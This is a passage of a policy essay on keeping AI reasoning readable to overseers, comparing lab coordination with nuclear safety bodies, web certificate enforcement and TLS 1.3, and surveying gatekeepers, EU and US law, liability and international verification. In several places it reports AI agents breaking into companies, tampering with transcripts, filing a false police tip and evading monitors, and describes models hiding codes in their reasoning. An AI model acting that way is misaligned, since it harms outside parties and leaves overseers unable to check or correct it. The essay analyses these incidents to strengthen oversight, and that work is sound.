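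AI labs share some of the blame for each other's accidents, but not equally. After the Hugging Face breach, senators demanded answers mainly from OpenAI, but the compulsory audits that one of them called for would affect every developer. Three Mile Island did much more harm to its whole industry, stopping the growth of nuclear power in the United States for decades. An AI accident that threatened every lab's business in the same way would give the labs a better reason to cooperate, but they would be foolish to wait for one.

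AI labs differ from nuclear utilities most in how they compete. King and Lenox noted that regulation had reduced economic competition between utilities. Most sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state officials approved, so a careless utility could save money but could not easily take customers from a careful one. For utilities, *g* and *c* in the game between labs would both have been close to zero, and every utility would have kept to good practice once it understood the danger. INPO mostly had to deal with ignorance and bad management, but an AI pact would also have to deal with companies that could gain customers by breaking it.

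#### The oil industry's doubts about INPO

The National Commission recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling but saw three obstacles, all of which AI labs share. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities do, they feared that inspectors would reveal trade secrets to competitors, and they wanted assurance that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. INPO shares lessons without naming the plant, which offers some help, but a frontier lab's new architecture might be recognisable from the lesson itself.

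The government controlled access to the seabed, so it could make membership of a safety body a condition of drilling for oil there. It lacks this advantage with AI because American developers need no comparable permission to train a model.

The National Commission also warned against letting voluntary schemes replace regulation. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later the agency's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". American electric utilities avoided federal rules on coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. The White House accord has the same weakness as long as nobody can compel its signatories to comply.

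#### Whether an insurer could fill the gap

Labs could form a mutual insurer, copying one part of the nuclear system without waiting for a regulator. The insurer could require inspections as a condition of cover and charge more for models whose reasoning was hard to read. If it could also collect extra premiums after a large loss, each lab would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would want to know how they were monitoring their models. The labs might also face less antitrust risk than if they agreed to boycott anyone who used latent reasoning, because the insurer would set a price instead of forbidding a design. A court could still object if the labs used the premiums to punish competitors.

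An AI insurer would have trouble setting fair premiums because there is no long record of AI accidents from which to estimate the risk. A rich lab could also cover its own losses instead of joining. Nuclear utilities cannot do this so easily, because federal rules require insurance and NEIL insures almost all of them. To have similar power, an AI insurer would need large customers or a government to require labs to buy its insurance.

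## Lessons from web certificates and encryption standards

Most technical standards need no insurer, inspector or regulator to enforce them. A manufacturer that sold lamps with an unusual plug would lose its customers, because the plug would not fit the customers' sockets. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that browsers and websites use to encrypt what they send each other, works the same way. The browser and the website must exchange the same kinds of message in the same order, so a website that used its own version would fail to load.

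In the prisoner's dilemma between labs, a lab that defects alone gets 4 instead of 2. If defecting also made its product incompatible with its customers' software, and this lowered its payoff by 3, it would get only 1 and have no reason to defect. Nobody would have to watch for a breach, because a lab that defected would start losing customers immediately.

Readable reasoning has no such protection. A customer sends a request to a model and gets back an answer or an action, so if the developer moved the reasoning into loops or latent feedback, the customer's software would still work, perhaps faster. Businesses have been using GPT-6 Astra since September without knowing whether it loops.

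The need to stay compatible protects a feature only if the other side would notice a change to it. Two important features of web security lacked that protection, so the companies and engineers responsible had to find other ways to enforce them.

### Certificates and the DigiNotar breach

A browser that connects to a bank's website must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. The website therefore presents a certificate, a signed statement linking its address to its key. Companies called certificate authorities check who controls an address and sign the certificates. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts, and normally any of them can sign a certificate for any website. If an authority mistakenly gives an impostor a certificate for the bank's address, browsers will accept it as they would the real one.

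In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach nine days later, revoked the rogue certificates it found and believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed one for google.com, which attackers used for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The breach became public only when someone posted that certificate online on 28 August.

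*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with them, so a log with no sign of rogue certificates did not prove that none had been issued. Browser makers and others blacklisted every DigiNotar certificate, and the company went bankrupt, as De Tomas Colatin recounts in *DigiNotar (2011)*.

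Under Certificate Transparency, an authority submits a certificate to public logs before issuing it, and cannot alter the logs afterward. The logs return signed timestamps, which the authority attaches to the certificate and the browser checks when it connects. Logging does not prevent a bad certificate, but it makes one much harder to hide. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never asked for, and anyone can check whether an authority is following the rules.

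### How Chrome made logging compulsory

An authority gained little by logging its own certificates if others did not, and logging exposed its mistakes. Google's Chrome browser solved this by gradually refusing certificates without timestamps, in stages that Google's *Certificate Transparency* sets out:

| Starting date | Certificates that authorities had to log | What Chrome did if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
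| January 2015 | Extended Validation certificates, which involve extra identity checks | Removed their special status, without a warning |
| June 2016 | All new certificates from Symantec | Rejected them |
| After 30 April 2018 | All new publicly trusted certificates | Showed a full-page warning |

Symantec came first because of its own errors. *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (arkadiyt, 2018) reports that in September 2015 the company issued about 2,600 certificates that nobody had requested, including some for google.com.

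In *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, O'Brien (2018) reminded all certificate authorities of the final deadline nearly three months ahead and exempted certificates that organisations issue for their own networks. The deadline also exposed honest mistakes, as when an employee of GlobalSign, another authority, wrote in the same discussion that some of its timestamps had turned out to be invalid and that it would fix the problem before the deadline.

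#### Removing Symantec and Entrust

In January 2017 someone publicly questioned another batch of Symantec certificates. Symantec at first reported 127, but the number grew to at least 30,000 as Google's Chrome team asked more questions. Symantec had also let at least four other organisations issue certificates without enough supervision.

Symantec was hard to punish because many websites depended on it, and in early 2015 it had issued more than 30% of valid certificates. In its March 2017 proposal, Google noted that when only one browser rejects an authority, people often blame the browser. Some website owners were angry that they would have to deal with the consequences of Symantec's mistakes. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) therefore gave website owners until October 2018 to replace the last of their old certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business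 to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

Chrome removed another large authority, Entrust, in 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, rather than a single disaster. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blames a misreading of the industry's requirements, followed by further errors that it says did not affect security. Browser makers had tolerated mistakes for years, but Google acted when the same company kept failing to fix them. Labs could similarly tolerate occasional accidental training on reasoning text, but act when a lab repeatedly fails to fix the problem.

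The logs also made this removal less disruptive. Chrome used their timestamps to tell when Entrust had issued each certificate, so it could reject new ones while accepting old ones until they expired. A penalty that harms fewer bystanders is easier to carry out, which makes the threat of it more believable. In AI, a gatekeeper could similarly refuse a developer's next model while letting customers keep using the current one.

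### The vote for 47-day certificates

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. To pass, a rule needs at least two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers. The forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), which proposed shorter lifetimes for certificates, failed in both groups. Google and Mozilla supported it, Microsoft and Qihoo 360 opposed it, and Apple abstained.

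A similar ballot failed in 2019. Apple then announced that its products would reject new certificates that lasted more than 398 days, and other browser makers followed. In 2025 Apple proposed a further cut, which 25 certificate authorities and all four browser makers that voted supported. Five authorities abstained and none voted against it, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*.

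Automatic renewal had made short lifetimes more practical by then, which may have persuaded some authorities. But the authorities also knew that Apple had acted alone before. A standards body for AI might reach agreement more easily if its members knew that a gatekeeper would impose a rule without their consent.

The ballot's supporters also argued that cancelling a bad certificate often fails in practice, because someone has to notice the problem, the authority has to act and browsers have to receive the notice. Expiry doesn't depend on any of these steps. An auditor's approval of an AI model could also expire, for example after 90 days. A developer that secretly changed its training would then face another check within three months, which is shorter than even the four-month limit for the less patient lab in the repeated game.

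Browser makers could enforce all this because they had unusual advantages. Almost every public certificate has to satisfy a few browsers, and a browser can check timestamps without trusting the certificate authority. A website that loses its certificate can quickly buy an equivalent one elsewhere. AI models differ far more than certificates do, so a gatekeeper that refused the best model would leave its customers with a worse product.

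Google also had a conflict of interest, because it was setting up its own certificate authority. In the forum thread *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, one user wondered whether this explained Google's action against Symantec, while another thought Symantec's failures were the more likely reason. The public evidence favours the second explanation. The suspicion was easier to test because Google had published its evidence and invited objections. An AI gatekeeper with similar conflicts would need to be at least as open.

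### What TLS 1.3 took away from the banks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, completed TLS 1.3 in 2018. In older versions, a browser could choose a secret and encrypt it with the website's long-lived public key. Anyone with the matching private key could then decrypt the conversation, even from an old recording. Banks relied on this to inspect their own traffic, giving copies of their keys to monitoring devices that passively decrypted all of it.

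TLS 1.3 removed this method and required ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, which uses fresh secrets. A toy version uses the public numbers 5 and 23. The website picks a secret, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The browser picks its own secret, 15, and sends the remainder when 5¹⁵ is divided by 23, which is 19. The website then divides 19⁶ by 23, the browser divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their shared key. Real systems use numbers so large that an eavesdropper who sees the 8 and the 19 cannot work out the 2.

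Both sides then delete their secrets, so a thief who later steals the website's long-lived key cannot decrypt past conversations. This property, called forward secrecy, also prevents a bank's monitoring device from decrypting them.

#### The banks' objection

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, a group representing about 100 large American financial companies, asked the IETF to delay the TLS 1.3 encryption standard. He wrote that banks needed to decrypt traffic to find malware, detect fraud and trace faults. The law also required them to keep readable records of what certain employees, such as brokers, wrote to customers. He argued that software on each employee's computer was a poor substitute because the employee controlled the computer and could try to get around it.

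Banks wanted to see network traffic in a form their employees could not edit, much as AI overseers want to read reasoning text that the model has not learned to disguise.

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) replied to the banks, "My view concerning your request: no." He explained, "We're trying to build a more secure internet," and added that they were late, because the working group had removed the old method about a dozen drafts earlier. AI developers choose their architectures in private, so outsiders may not learn of a decision they could object to until the model is finished.

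The banks did have some support. At an IETF meeting in July 2017, participants were evenly split over whether to work on monitoring inside data centres, according to Russ Housley (2017). One proposal would have let a server reuse the same secret for every connection and share it with monitoring devices. The IETF declined to make it a standard. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) then proposed an extension that would require both sides of a connection to agree to the monitoring.

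IETF (2018) minutes from March 2018 record several objections to the proposal: a browser could not tell who would receive the key, governments might force companies to hand over keys, and the proposal had not undergone the security analysis that TLS 1.3 had. The meeting ended with no consensus to adopt it.

#### The rival variant

The companies found a more welcoming standards body in ETSI. In late 2018 it announced a variant called Enterprise TLS, or eTLS, which it described as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI, 2018). In the toy example, a server using eTLS would keep 6 as its secret for many connections and give a copy to its monitoring devices. Belyavsky (2018), in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, quotes a requirement that the server's certificate disclose the use of eTLS, but a browser that didn't look for this notice would connect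 as usual.

The IETF's security directors objected mainly to the name. In a 2018 statement, they conceded that ordinary TLS 1.3 software could connect to an eTLS server, so incompatibility did not protect forward secrecy, which TLS 1.3's designers had made mandatory. ETSI agreed to rename the variant Enterprise Transport Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, still called it a look-alike that invisibly weakened security.

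If a standards body owned a label for readable reasoning, it could defend that label as the IETF defended the name TLS, and stop a lab from applying it to a model that used words as a private code in its reasoning. The body would still need inspectors to detect the code.

#### How the banks got their monitoring back

EFF pointed out that companies could record data on their own servers instead of decrypting it in transit. Souppaya, Wells and colleagues (2025) demonstrated several ways to monitor traffic, live or afterwards, while complying with the standard in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*. Staff of JPMorgan Chase and U.S. Bank contributed to the guide, and the US standards agency published the final version in September 2025, nine years after the banks' letter (Newhouse, 2025). TLS 1.3 was already in wide use by January 2026, when Salz and Aviram (2026)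 published *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3*.

The IETF's refusal looks justified in hindsight, because it protected everyone's past conversations and the banks eventually got workable replacements. A developer might argue that AI labs should likewise adopt the more efficient architecture now and rebuild the monitoring later.

The analogy with banks and TLS 1.3 fails because the banks' traffic was always readable at each end of the connection, so they only needed a new way to collect information that already existed on their own machines. A model that reasons in latent states may leave no readable version of its reasoning anywhere. Banks could also keep using TLS 1.2 until they had a new collection method, whereas a lab that waits for better interpretability tools before adopting latent reasoning may lose customers to one that doesn't.

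### Who could act as gatekeeper for AI

A system like Chrome's could work for AI if auditors published short-lived approvals in a public log and a gatekeeper refused any model without a current approval. The gatekeeper would also have to confirm that it was dealing with the model the auditor had tested. This is harder than checking a web certificate, which a browser can do itself, because a customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot see what is running. The candidate gatekeepers differ in how far they could overcome this problem.

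| Possible gatekeeper | What it could refuse | Reach over a lab's internal models | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Computing power, or a place in their model catalogues | High where the lab rents its computers | They invest in labs and build rival models |
| Large customers | Contracts | Low, unless the contract covers the whole company | They want the best model at the lowest price |
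| Insurers | Cover, or a lower premium | Moderate, if they can inspect | Labs can manage without them |
| Government buyers | Public contracts | Moderate, if the contract requires inspection | They want the most capable model too |
| Agent protocols | Messages in the wrong format | None | Companies can add private extensions |

#### Cloud providers

Cloud providers have the most power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computers to AI developers and sell other companies' models to their own customers. They could require approval before running any model, including one that the developer used only internally. When a model runs on their machines, they can also confirm more easily than a customer can that it is the one the auditor approved. A lab with its own data centres could avoid needing approval to run its models, but it might still want to sell them through the cloud providers' catalogues.

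They also have some motive, since badly monitored models can harm hosting companies themselves, as the July breach did at Modal Labs.

Cloud providers have worse conflicts of interest than Google had with Symantec. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three build their own models. Google could use a rule on readable reasoning to delay a competitor, or keep the rule weak because Gemini would also have to meet it. An independent auditor could decide which models pass, but the cloud provider would still have to enforce the decision against a company it partly owned or its own AI division.

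A single cloud provider would also face the problem Google described in 2017. If it alone refused a popular model, its customers would blame it and could move to a competitor. Cloud providers would therefore be in an assurance game of their own. An agreement among them to refuse a lab could look like an illegal boycott.

#### Large customers and their insurers

Big customers have fewer conflicts of interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains 5 by abandoning readable reasoning alone, and no longer wants to once that gain falls below 3. Customers who accounted for more than 40% of the gain could push it below 3 by refusing to buy from such a lab. No single bank is that large, but many companies could each put the same requirement for readable reasoning in their contracts.

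Banks are the buyers most likely to care about readable reasoning. They spent years fighting to keep the ability to inspect their own network traffic, partly because regulators hold them responsible for what their employees write. If AI agents take over some of that work, banks will want to know why an agent approved a payment or gave a client certain advice. Other buyers have less reason to pay more for readable reasoning, since much of the harm from a badly monitored model would fall on outsiders.

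Customers would still have to rely on an auditor, because most cannot see the full reasoning. The condition would also have to cover the lab's internal models. Chrome's developers judged Symantec and Entrust on their conduct as certificate authorities, regardless of which websites had bought the faulty certificates. A contract could similarly require an auditor to check every model the lab uses.

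Insurers that cover labs' customers against cyberattacks might be more useful than a mutual insurer that labs could decline to join. They could charge a hospital or bank less for using only approved models, which would give it a financial reason to ask labs for approved models. The insurers would first need evidence that such models cause fewer losses, and there is little so far.

#### Government buyers

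A government can set conditions in its own contracts without passing a law that binds every developer. Defence and intelligence agencies have a strong motive to do so, because an AI agent with secret plans could do great damage on their networks. They also have staff who can inspect sensitive technology under secrecy rules.

But these agencies compete with other countries and may not want to give up a more capable model. A lab that earns most of its money from private customers could also turn down the contract. Government purchasing would therefore work best if banks and other regulated companies required the same approval, so that a lab without it would lose several markets at once.

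#### Protocols between agents

Agents from different companies need a shared language, so communication between them is the one place where readable AI text could be self-enforcing. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another. Both mainly use structured text. One lab's model cannot normally interpret another's internal states, so an agent that sent its hidden state to another lab's model would get no useful reply. Developers already have a commercial reason to keep these messages in a common format.

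The companies that maintain these protocols could require agents to message each other in ordinary language or documented code, and each side to keep a copy its overseers can read. This would take little effort and be easiest to do before companies build products around other formats. Many of these companies also develop AI, but none would gain much from a format its partners' agents could not read.

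This would keep only the messages between agents readable. An agent could reason in loops for any length of time and then send a clear message. Agents inside one company could share internal states without using the public protocol. As the eTLS dispute showed, two companies could also keep to the standard format while giving the contents a meaning that only their own software could interpret.

Large customers are probably the best place to start. Cloud providers have more power, but more of them would have to act against their own investments. Customers could copy the order in which Chrome introduced certificate logging. A bank might first favour labs with an approval, then require one from any lab caught breaking its promises, and finally buy only from labs with one. If enough customers did this, cloud providers could adopt the same condition with less fear of losing business.

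## Government rules and developers outside the agreement

Customers can punish a lab for abandoning readable reasoning only if the lab needs their business. A government can set rules for every developer that sells in its territory, including those that refused to join a pact, and fine those that break them. It can also consider the interests of people and companies that buy nothing from AI labs, such as the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. A law also avoids most of the competition-law risk that labs would face under a pact.

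### The policy options of September 2025

Delaney and colleagues considered three ways to keep AI reasoning readable. Which one they choose depends on how the monitorability tax compares with the benefit to society.

| Mechanism | When it fits | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement between companies | The tax is fairly low | Every leading lab promises to keep its models' reasoning monitorable |
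| Domestic policy | Promises are too weak, but the public benefit still exceeds the tax | A law covering all sufficiently advanced models, or a condition in government contracts |
| International agreement | Governments fear that research will move abroad or that their own industry will fall behind | The United States, China and others accept the same limit |

When the tax on readable reasoning is higher, a lab gains more by abandoning such reasoning, so the mechanism must impose a larger penalty to deter the lab.

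Nobody knows how much efficiency developers will lose by keeping AI reasoning readable. Delaney's team asked an informal sample of technical safety researchers how much more efficient latent reasoning would be than readable reasoning by the time of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The median answer was tenfold, but the answers varied hugely. Delaney guessed that coordination would probably fail if the gain were more than about threefold.

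The gains measured so far are much smaller. Wang and colleagues' latent feedback improved performance as much as training on about 1.5 times as many tokens, but it took 28% to 50% more computation, for a net efficiency gain of between zero and about 17%. The result suggests that governments still have time to prepare, though the models were small, so it does not rule out a much larger gain at the frontier.

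Whatever the tax turns out to be, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability evaluations, governments build the means to verify compliance, and outside researchers look for ways to monitor new architectures in case the old ones disappear. A government that waited until labs switched to latent reasoning would have to build its inspection system while companies were defending finished products.

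### Whether coordination could backfire

Delaney was unsure whether keeping reasoning readable for a short time would help. It might give researchers a few more years to study how AI systems behave. But if the agreement then collapsed, labs could rush to apply their accumulated computing power to architectures they had avoided. Capabilities might then jump just as overseers lost their best source of evidence.

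The size of the jump depends on how large a gain labs had held back. Suppose ordinary research makes AI training three times as efficient every year. A threefold gain from latent reasoning would then deliver a year's progress at once, and a tenfold gain about 25 months' worth. Delaney guesses that an agreement would probably not survive a gain above threefold, which limits the jump that could follow a voluntary agreement. A law could hold back a larger gain for longer, so the danger is greater with a strict ban.

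Governments could reduce the danger by raising a cap on opaque serial depth in steps, with new tests at each step. They could also let researchers study latent reasoning in small models during the ban, so that monitoring methods would exist before anyone scaled up the architecture. That research would also improve the forbidden designs. On balance, the objection is a good reason to plan how a ban would end, but it does little to justify letting readability disappear now, when the measured gains are small.

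Delaney also had doubts about the options paper's focus on architectures that do not reason in text at all. As the team was finishing the paper, OpenAI and Apollo Research published passages from OpenAI's o3 model that were hard to decipher even though the model reasoned in ordinary tokens. This affects what a law should cover, because a ban on latent reasoning would not have addressed those passages.

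A required score could also be misleading. One researcher who largely agreed with the options paper pointed out that a model reasoning in a hidden code could still score well. A model that gave nonsensical reasons for trivial answers could score badly, even though overseers could still rely on its text if it had to reason readably to cause a catastrophe. A legal test should therefore focus on dangerous tasks that need long reasoning.

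### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety chapter refers directly to chains of thought (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

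| Subject | Operative words | Effect on signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators, after release | "if available" | They give evaluators free access to the reasoning of their most capable models on the market |
| Evaluation teams | "as appropriate" | They give testers access to reasoning text, internal activity and other technical details |
| Report to the EU's AI Office | "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" | They report information needed to judge whether safeguards work, with this as an example |
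| Safety measures | "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" | They may filter out training data that could cause these |

The report to the AI Office could reveal the most. It must include a high-level description of the model's architecture and how it differs from the developer's other models, as well as the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version covering major changes in risk, which is where a loss of legibility should be reported.

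OpenAI has signed the Code. If GPT-6 Astra went on sale in the EU on 3 September, the full report was due by 24 September. The AI Office may therefore already know whether Astra loops, which OpenAI has not made public. But a high-level description could leave this out, and the Office must protect commercial secrets, so the report gives rival labs little direct assurance.

The Code sets no minimum level of legibility and doesn't prohibit latent reasoning or training on the reasoning text. The words "if available" also give developers an incentive to drop written reasoning, because a developer whose model writes none has none to hand over. The Commission could correct this by requiring developers that remove the text to give evaluators another way to inspect the model's reasoning.

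Evaluators would benefit in other ways if the Commission enforced the Code strictly. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. When evaluators are given access to a model after its release, the developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. That is soon enough to deter even the less patient lab in the repeated game.

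The Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may comply with the Act without following the Code. Meta and four leading Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai) have not signed the Code. They must still obey the Act if they place the most advanced kind of model on the EU market, but the Commission would have to judge their different methods one by one.

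The rules are harder to apply to internal models because the Code ties the report to a model's release. Ansari cites research finding that, with only narrow exceptions, the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, but notes that nobody has properly worked out how the Act's duties apply while those systems are running.

### What California and New York require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, now similar to California's law after amendments, will follow on 1 January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), both laws use the same threshold for training computation and define a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

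Neither law requires developers to keep reasoning readable or to report when it becomes less readable. The closest provision requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, these include a model deceiving its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring". The bill text from the New York State Senate has nearly the same wording. Both definitions exclude behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so OpenAI would not have to report the tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors.

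Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that deception is reportable only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Even a serious case goes unreported if the developer never notices it. Suppose two developers each have a model that deceives its monitors in ten reportable ways. The first developer can read its model's reasoning and catches eight. The second can't read its model's reasoning and catches three, so it would file fewer reports and look safer to the state.

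California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses (Mayer Brown, 2025). This matters because a norm on readable reasoning is weakest for secret internal models. A cautious developer should probably discuss monitorability in the summary, but a developer could also call the risk low without giving a score or describing the architecture.

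The developer's published safety framework is another possible route. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, it must cover, among other things, how the developer assesses whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. A developer that relies on reading its model's reasoning would have to explain that safeguard in the framework, but it could rewrite the framework if it stopped relying on the reasoning.

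Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce rules under the state's amended act. If those powers extend to the content of disclosures, the department could also require developers to disclose a monitorability score and a range for opaque serial depth. Developers would then have to gather this evidence, and rivals could use it too if the department published it.

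### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Feature that could affect readable reasoning | Limit |
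|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Government evaluations could include monitorability | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | The regulator could consider monitorability before approving a release | Approval comes after the developer has trained the model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies could examine internal models and training code | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

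How well any of these rules protected readable reasoning would depend largely on what the regulator chose to test. A regulator that measured only dangerous capabilities might approve a model whose reasoning nobody could follow. Congress could prevent this by requiring every evaluation to cover monitorability, and leave the exact test to the regulator because the science is changing quickly.

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what rival labs need because it would let government evaluators see models before release. It would also make developers liable for harm their models cause to outsiders through unintended actions, which could change their incentive to keep a readable record.

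### Whether unreadable AI undermines accountability

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinise. They call the attack on Hugging Face a "conspiracy" by OpenAI's agents and mention several similar incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

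In law, conspiracy involves agreement and intention. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be convicted of conspiracy, but a court may still need to know why it acted. The agent might have followed a customer's instruction, misunderstood a task or looked for a way around its developer's controls. A different party could be responsible in each case, and because the agent's actions might look the same, its reasoning text can help a court tell the cases apart.

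The Hugging Face investigation supports this part of the argument. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the agents' written reasoning and messages were the outside investigators' main evidence. The investigators could not question the main model afterwards because OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers. METR found that agents had tampered with parts of a small share of the transcripts, but a court could still use the text when logs and other evidence support it, as it might use testimony from an unreliable witness.

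However, accountability does not always require readable reasoning. A court can hold a carmaker responsible for defective brakes, even though brakes have no reasoning to examine. Judges and juries cannot observe people's intentions directly, so they infer them from conduct. Outsiders who can check a result independently, such as a mathematical proof, may not need to know how the AI reached it. The claim that unreadable AI reasoning undermines accountability is therefore strongest for agents that act over long periods, where harm could have many causes.

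The legal rule also determines whether a developer benefits from unreadable reasoning. Suppose readable reasoning reduces accidents from ten to eight, each causing $10 million of damage. If victims must prove the developer was careless, they might succeed 60% of the time with the reasoning text and 30% without it.

| Legal rule | Developer pays with readable reasoning | Developer pays without it |
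|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove carelessness | 8 × $10m × 60% = $48m | 10 × $10m × 30% = $30m |
| Developer pays for all damage | 8 × $10m = $80m | 10 × $10m = $100m |

In this example, making its models' reasoning unreadable saves the developer $18 million if the law requires proof of carelessness, but costs it $20 million if the law makes it pay for all damage (strict liability). Liability could therefore encourage developers to make reasoning unreadable if victims have to prove fault from records the developers control. Legislators could avoid this with strict liability, or by having courts presume carelessness when a developer chose not to keep a readable record. Developers would also have to preserve the reasoning text, or liability could encourage them to delete it.

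### Chinese labs, open models and small firms

American law and any pact among American labs would not cover some capable developers. Chinese labs publish many of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone running such a model can see all the text it writes, so these developers often expose more reasoning than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do.

DeepSeek accepted a small monitorability tax. In its paper on R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, the company described rewarding the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. It did this mainly for readers' convenience. A law that treated every reward on reasoning text as defection would penalise a developer for making its model's reasoning more readable in this way.

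Chinese researchers are also working on latent reasoning. ByteDance researchers helped develop Ouro, the family of small looped models used in the monitorability study described earlier, and published its weights. But Redwood Research's depth measurements suggest that heavy looping had not become common in leading open models by November 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is common in Chinese labs' unreleased models.

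A developer that openly releases a model's weights cannot control what others do with them. A company could download a readable model and add loops or latent feedback through further training. Ansari concludes that this kind of modification can remove safeguards built into a model, though controls on the platform running it can survive. Cloud providers could therefore still check large open models run on their computers, but not smaller ones run on private machines.

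American start-ups can also fall outside the main rules. One with less than $500 million in revenue would not be a large developer under either state law, even if it had raised billions of dollars. If it trained a frontier model, it could still have to report critical incidents, but California would not require it to submit regular summaries of internal risk. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous an internal model might be, since a lab can train one before it sells anything.

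Thresholds based on training computation have a similar gap. In Ansari's example, a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model did much more computation in use. A looped model can do that extra computation without writing it down. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, so the model trained with 10²⁴ would fall below the threshold. A rule on readable reasoning should therefore also apply to models that match frontier models in tests, however much computation their training took.

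### Whether one outsider defeats the norm

As with gene synthesis, a norm that leaves out one developer is still worth having unless competition from that developer leads the others to abandon the norm. Whether this happens depends on how far behind the outside developer is and how much it gains from latent reasoning.

The best open Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. If the gap is six months and training efficiency normally triples every year, a developer outside the agreement would need an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times (3^0.5) to catch up.

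| Efficiency gain from latent reasoning | Equivalent progress | Position of an outsider six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 times | 1.7 months | Still more than four months behind |
| 1.5 times | 4.4 months | Still behind |
| 3 times | 12 months | Six months ahead |
| 10 times | 25 months | More than a year and a half ahead |

On today's evidence, one Chinese lab or start-up could not easily force the leaders to abandon readable reasoning. That would change if the gain were threefold or if the outsider were already level with the leaders. An outsider with a less capable but much cheaper model could also win customers who do not need the best one, which would raise *c*, the loss to labs that keep their reasoning readable.

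The leaders could also overreact. In the threshold example, a single defection spreads when another lab is ready to follow the first defection it sees. Labs that expect China to adopt latent reasoning might adopt it first, even though the outsiders' published models show no such change. Regularly measuring open models would make that mistake less likely.

### Checking an international rule

If latent reasoning let outsiders overtake the leaders, a domestic ban would be hard to sustain. Governments would then need an agreement among the main AI powers and some way to detect cheating. Delaney thought this would be difficult but possible if the United States and China both concluded that readable reasoning was in their interest.

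The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that rules for AI in data centres could be verified within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would install verification hardware in data centres and create a separate facility, trusted by both sides, that could run calculations on secret information without revealing it. To check a rule meant to keep reasoning readable, each country could submit a model's design to this facility, which would report only whether the model's depth was below the limit.

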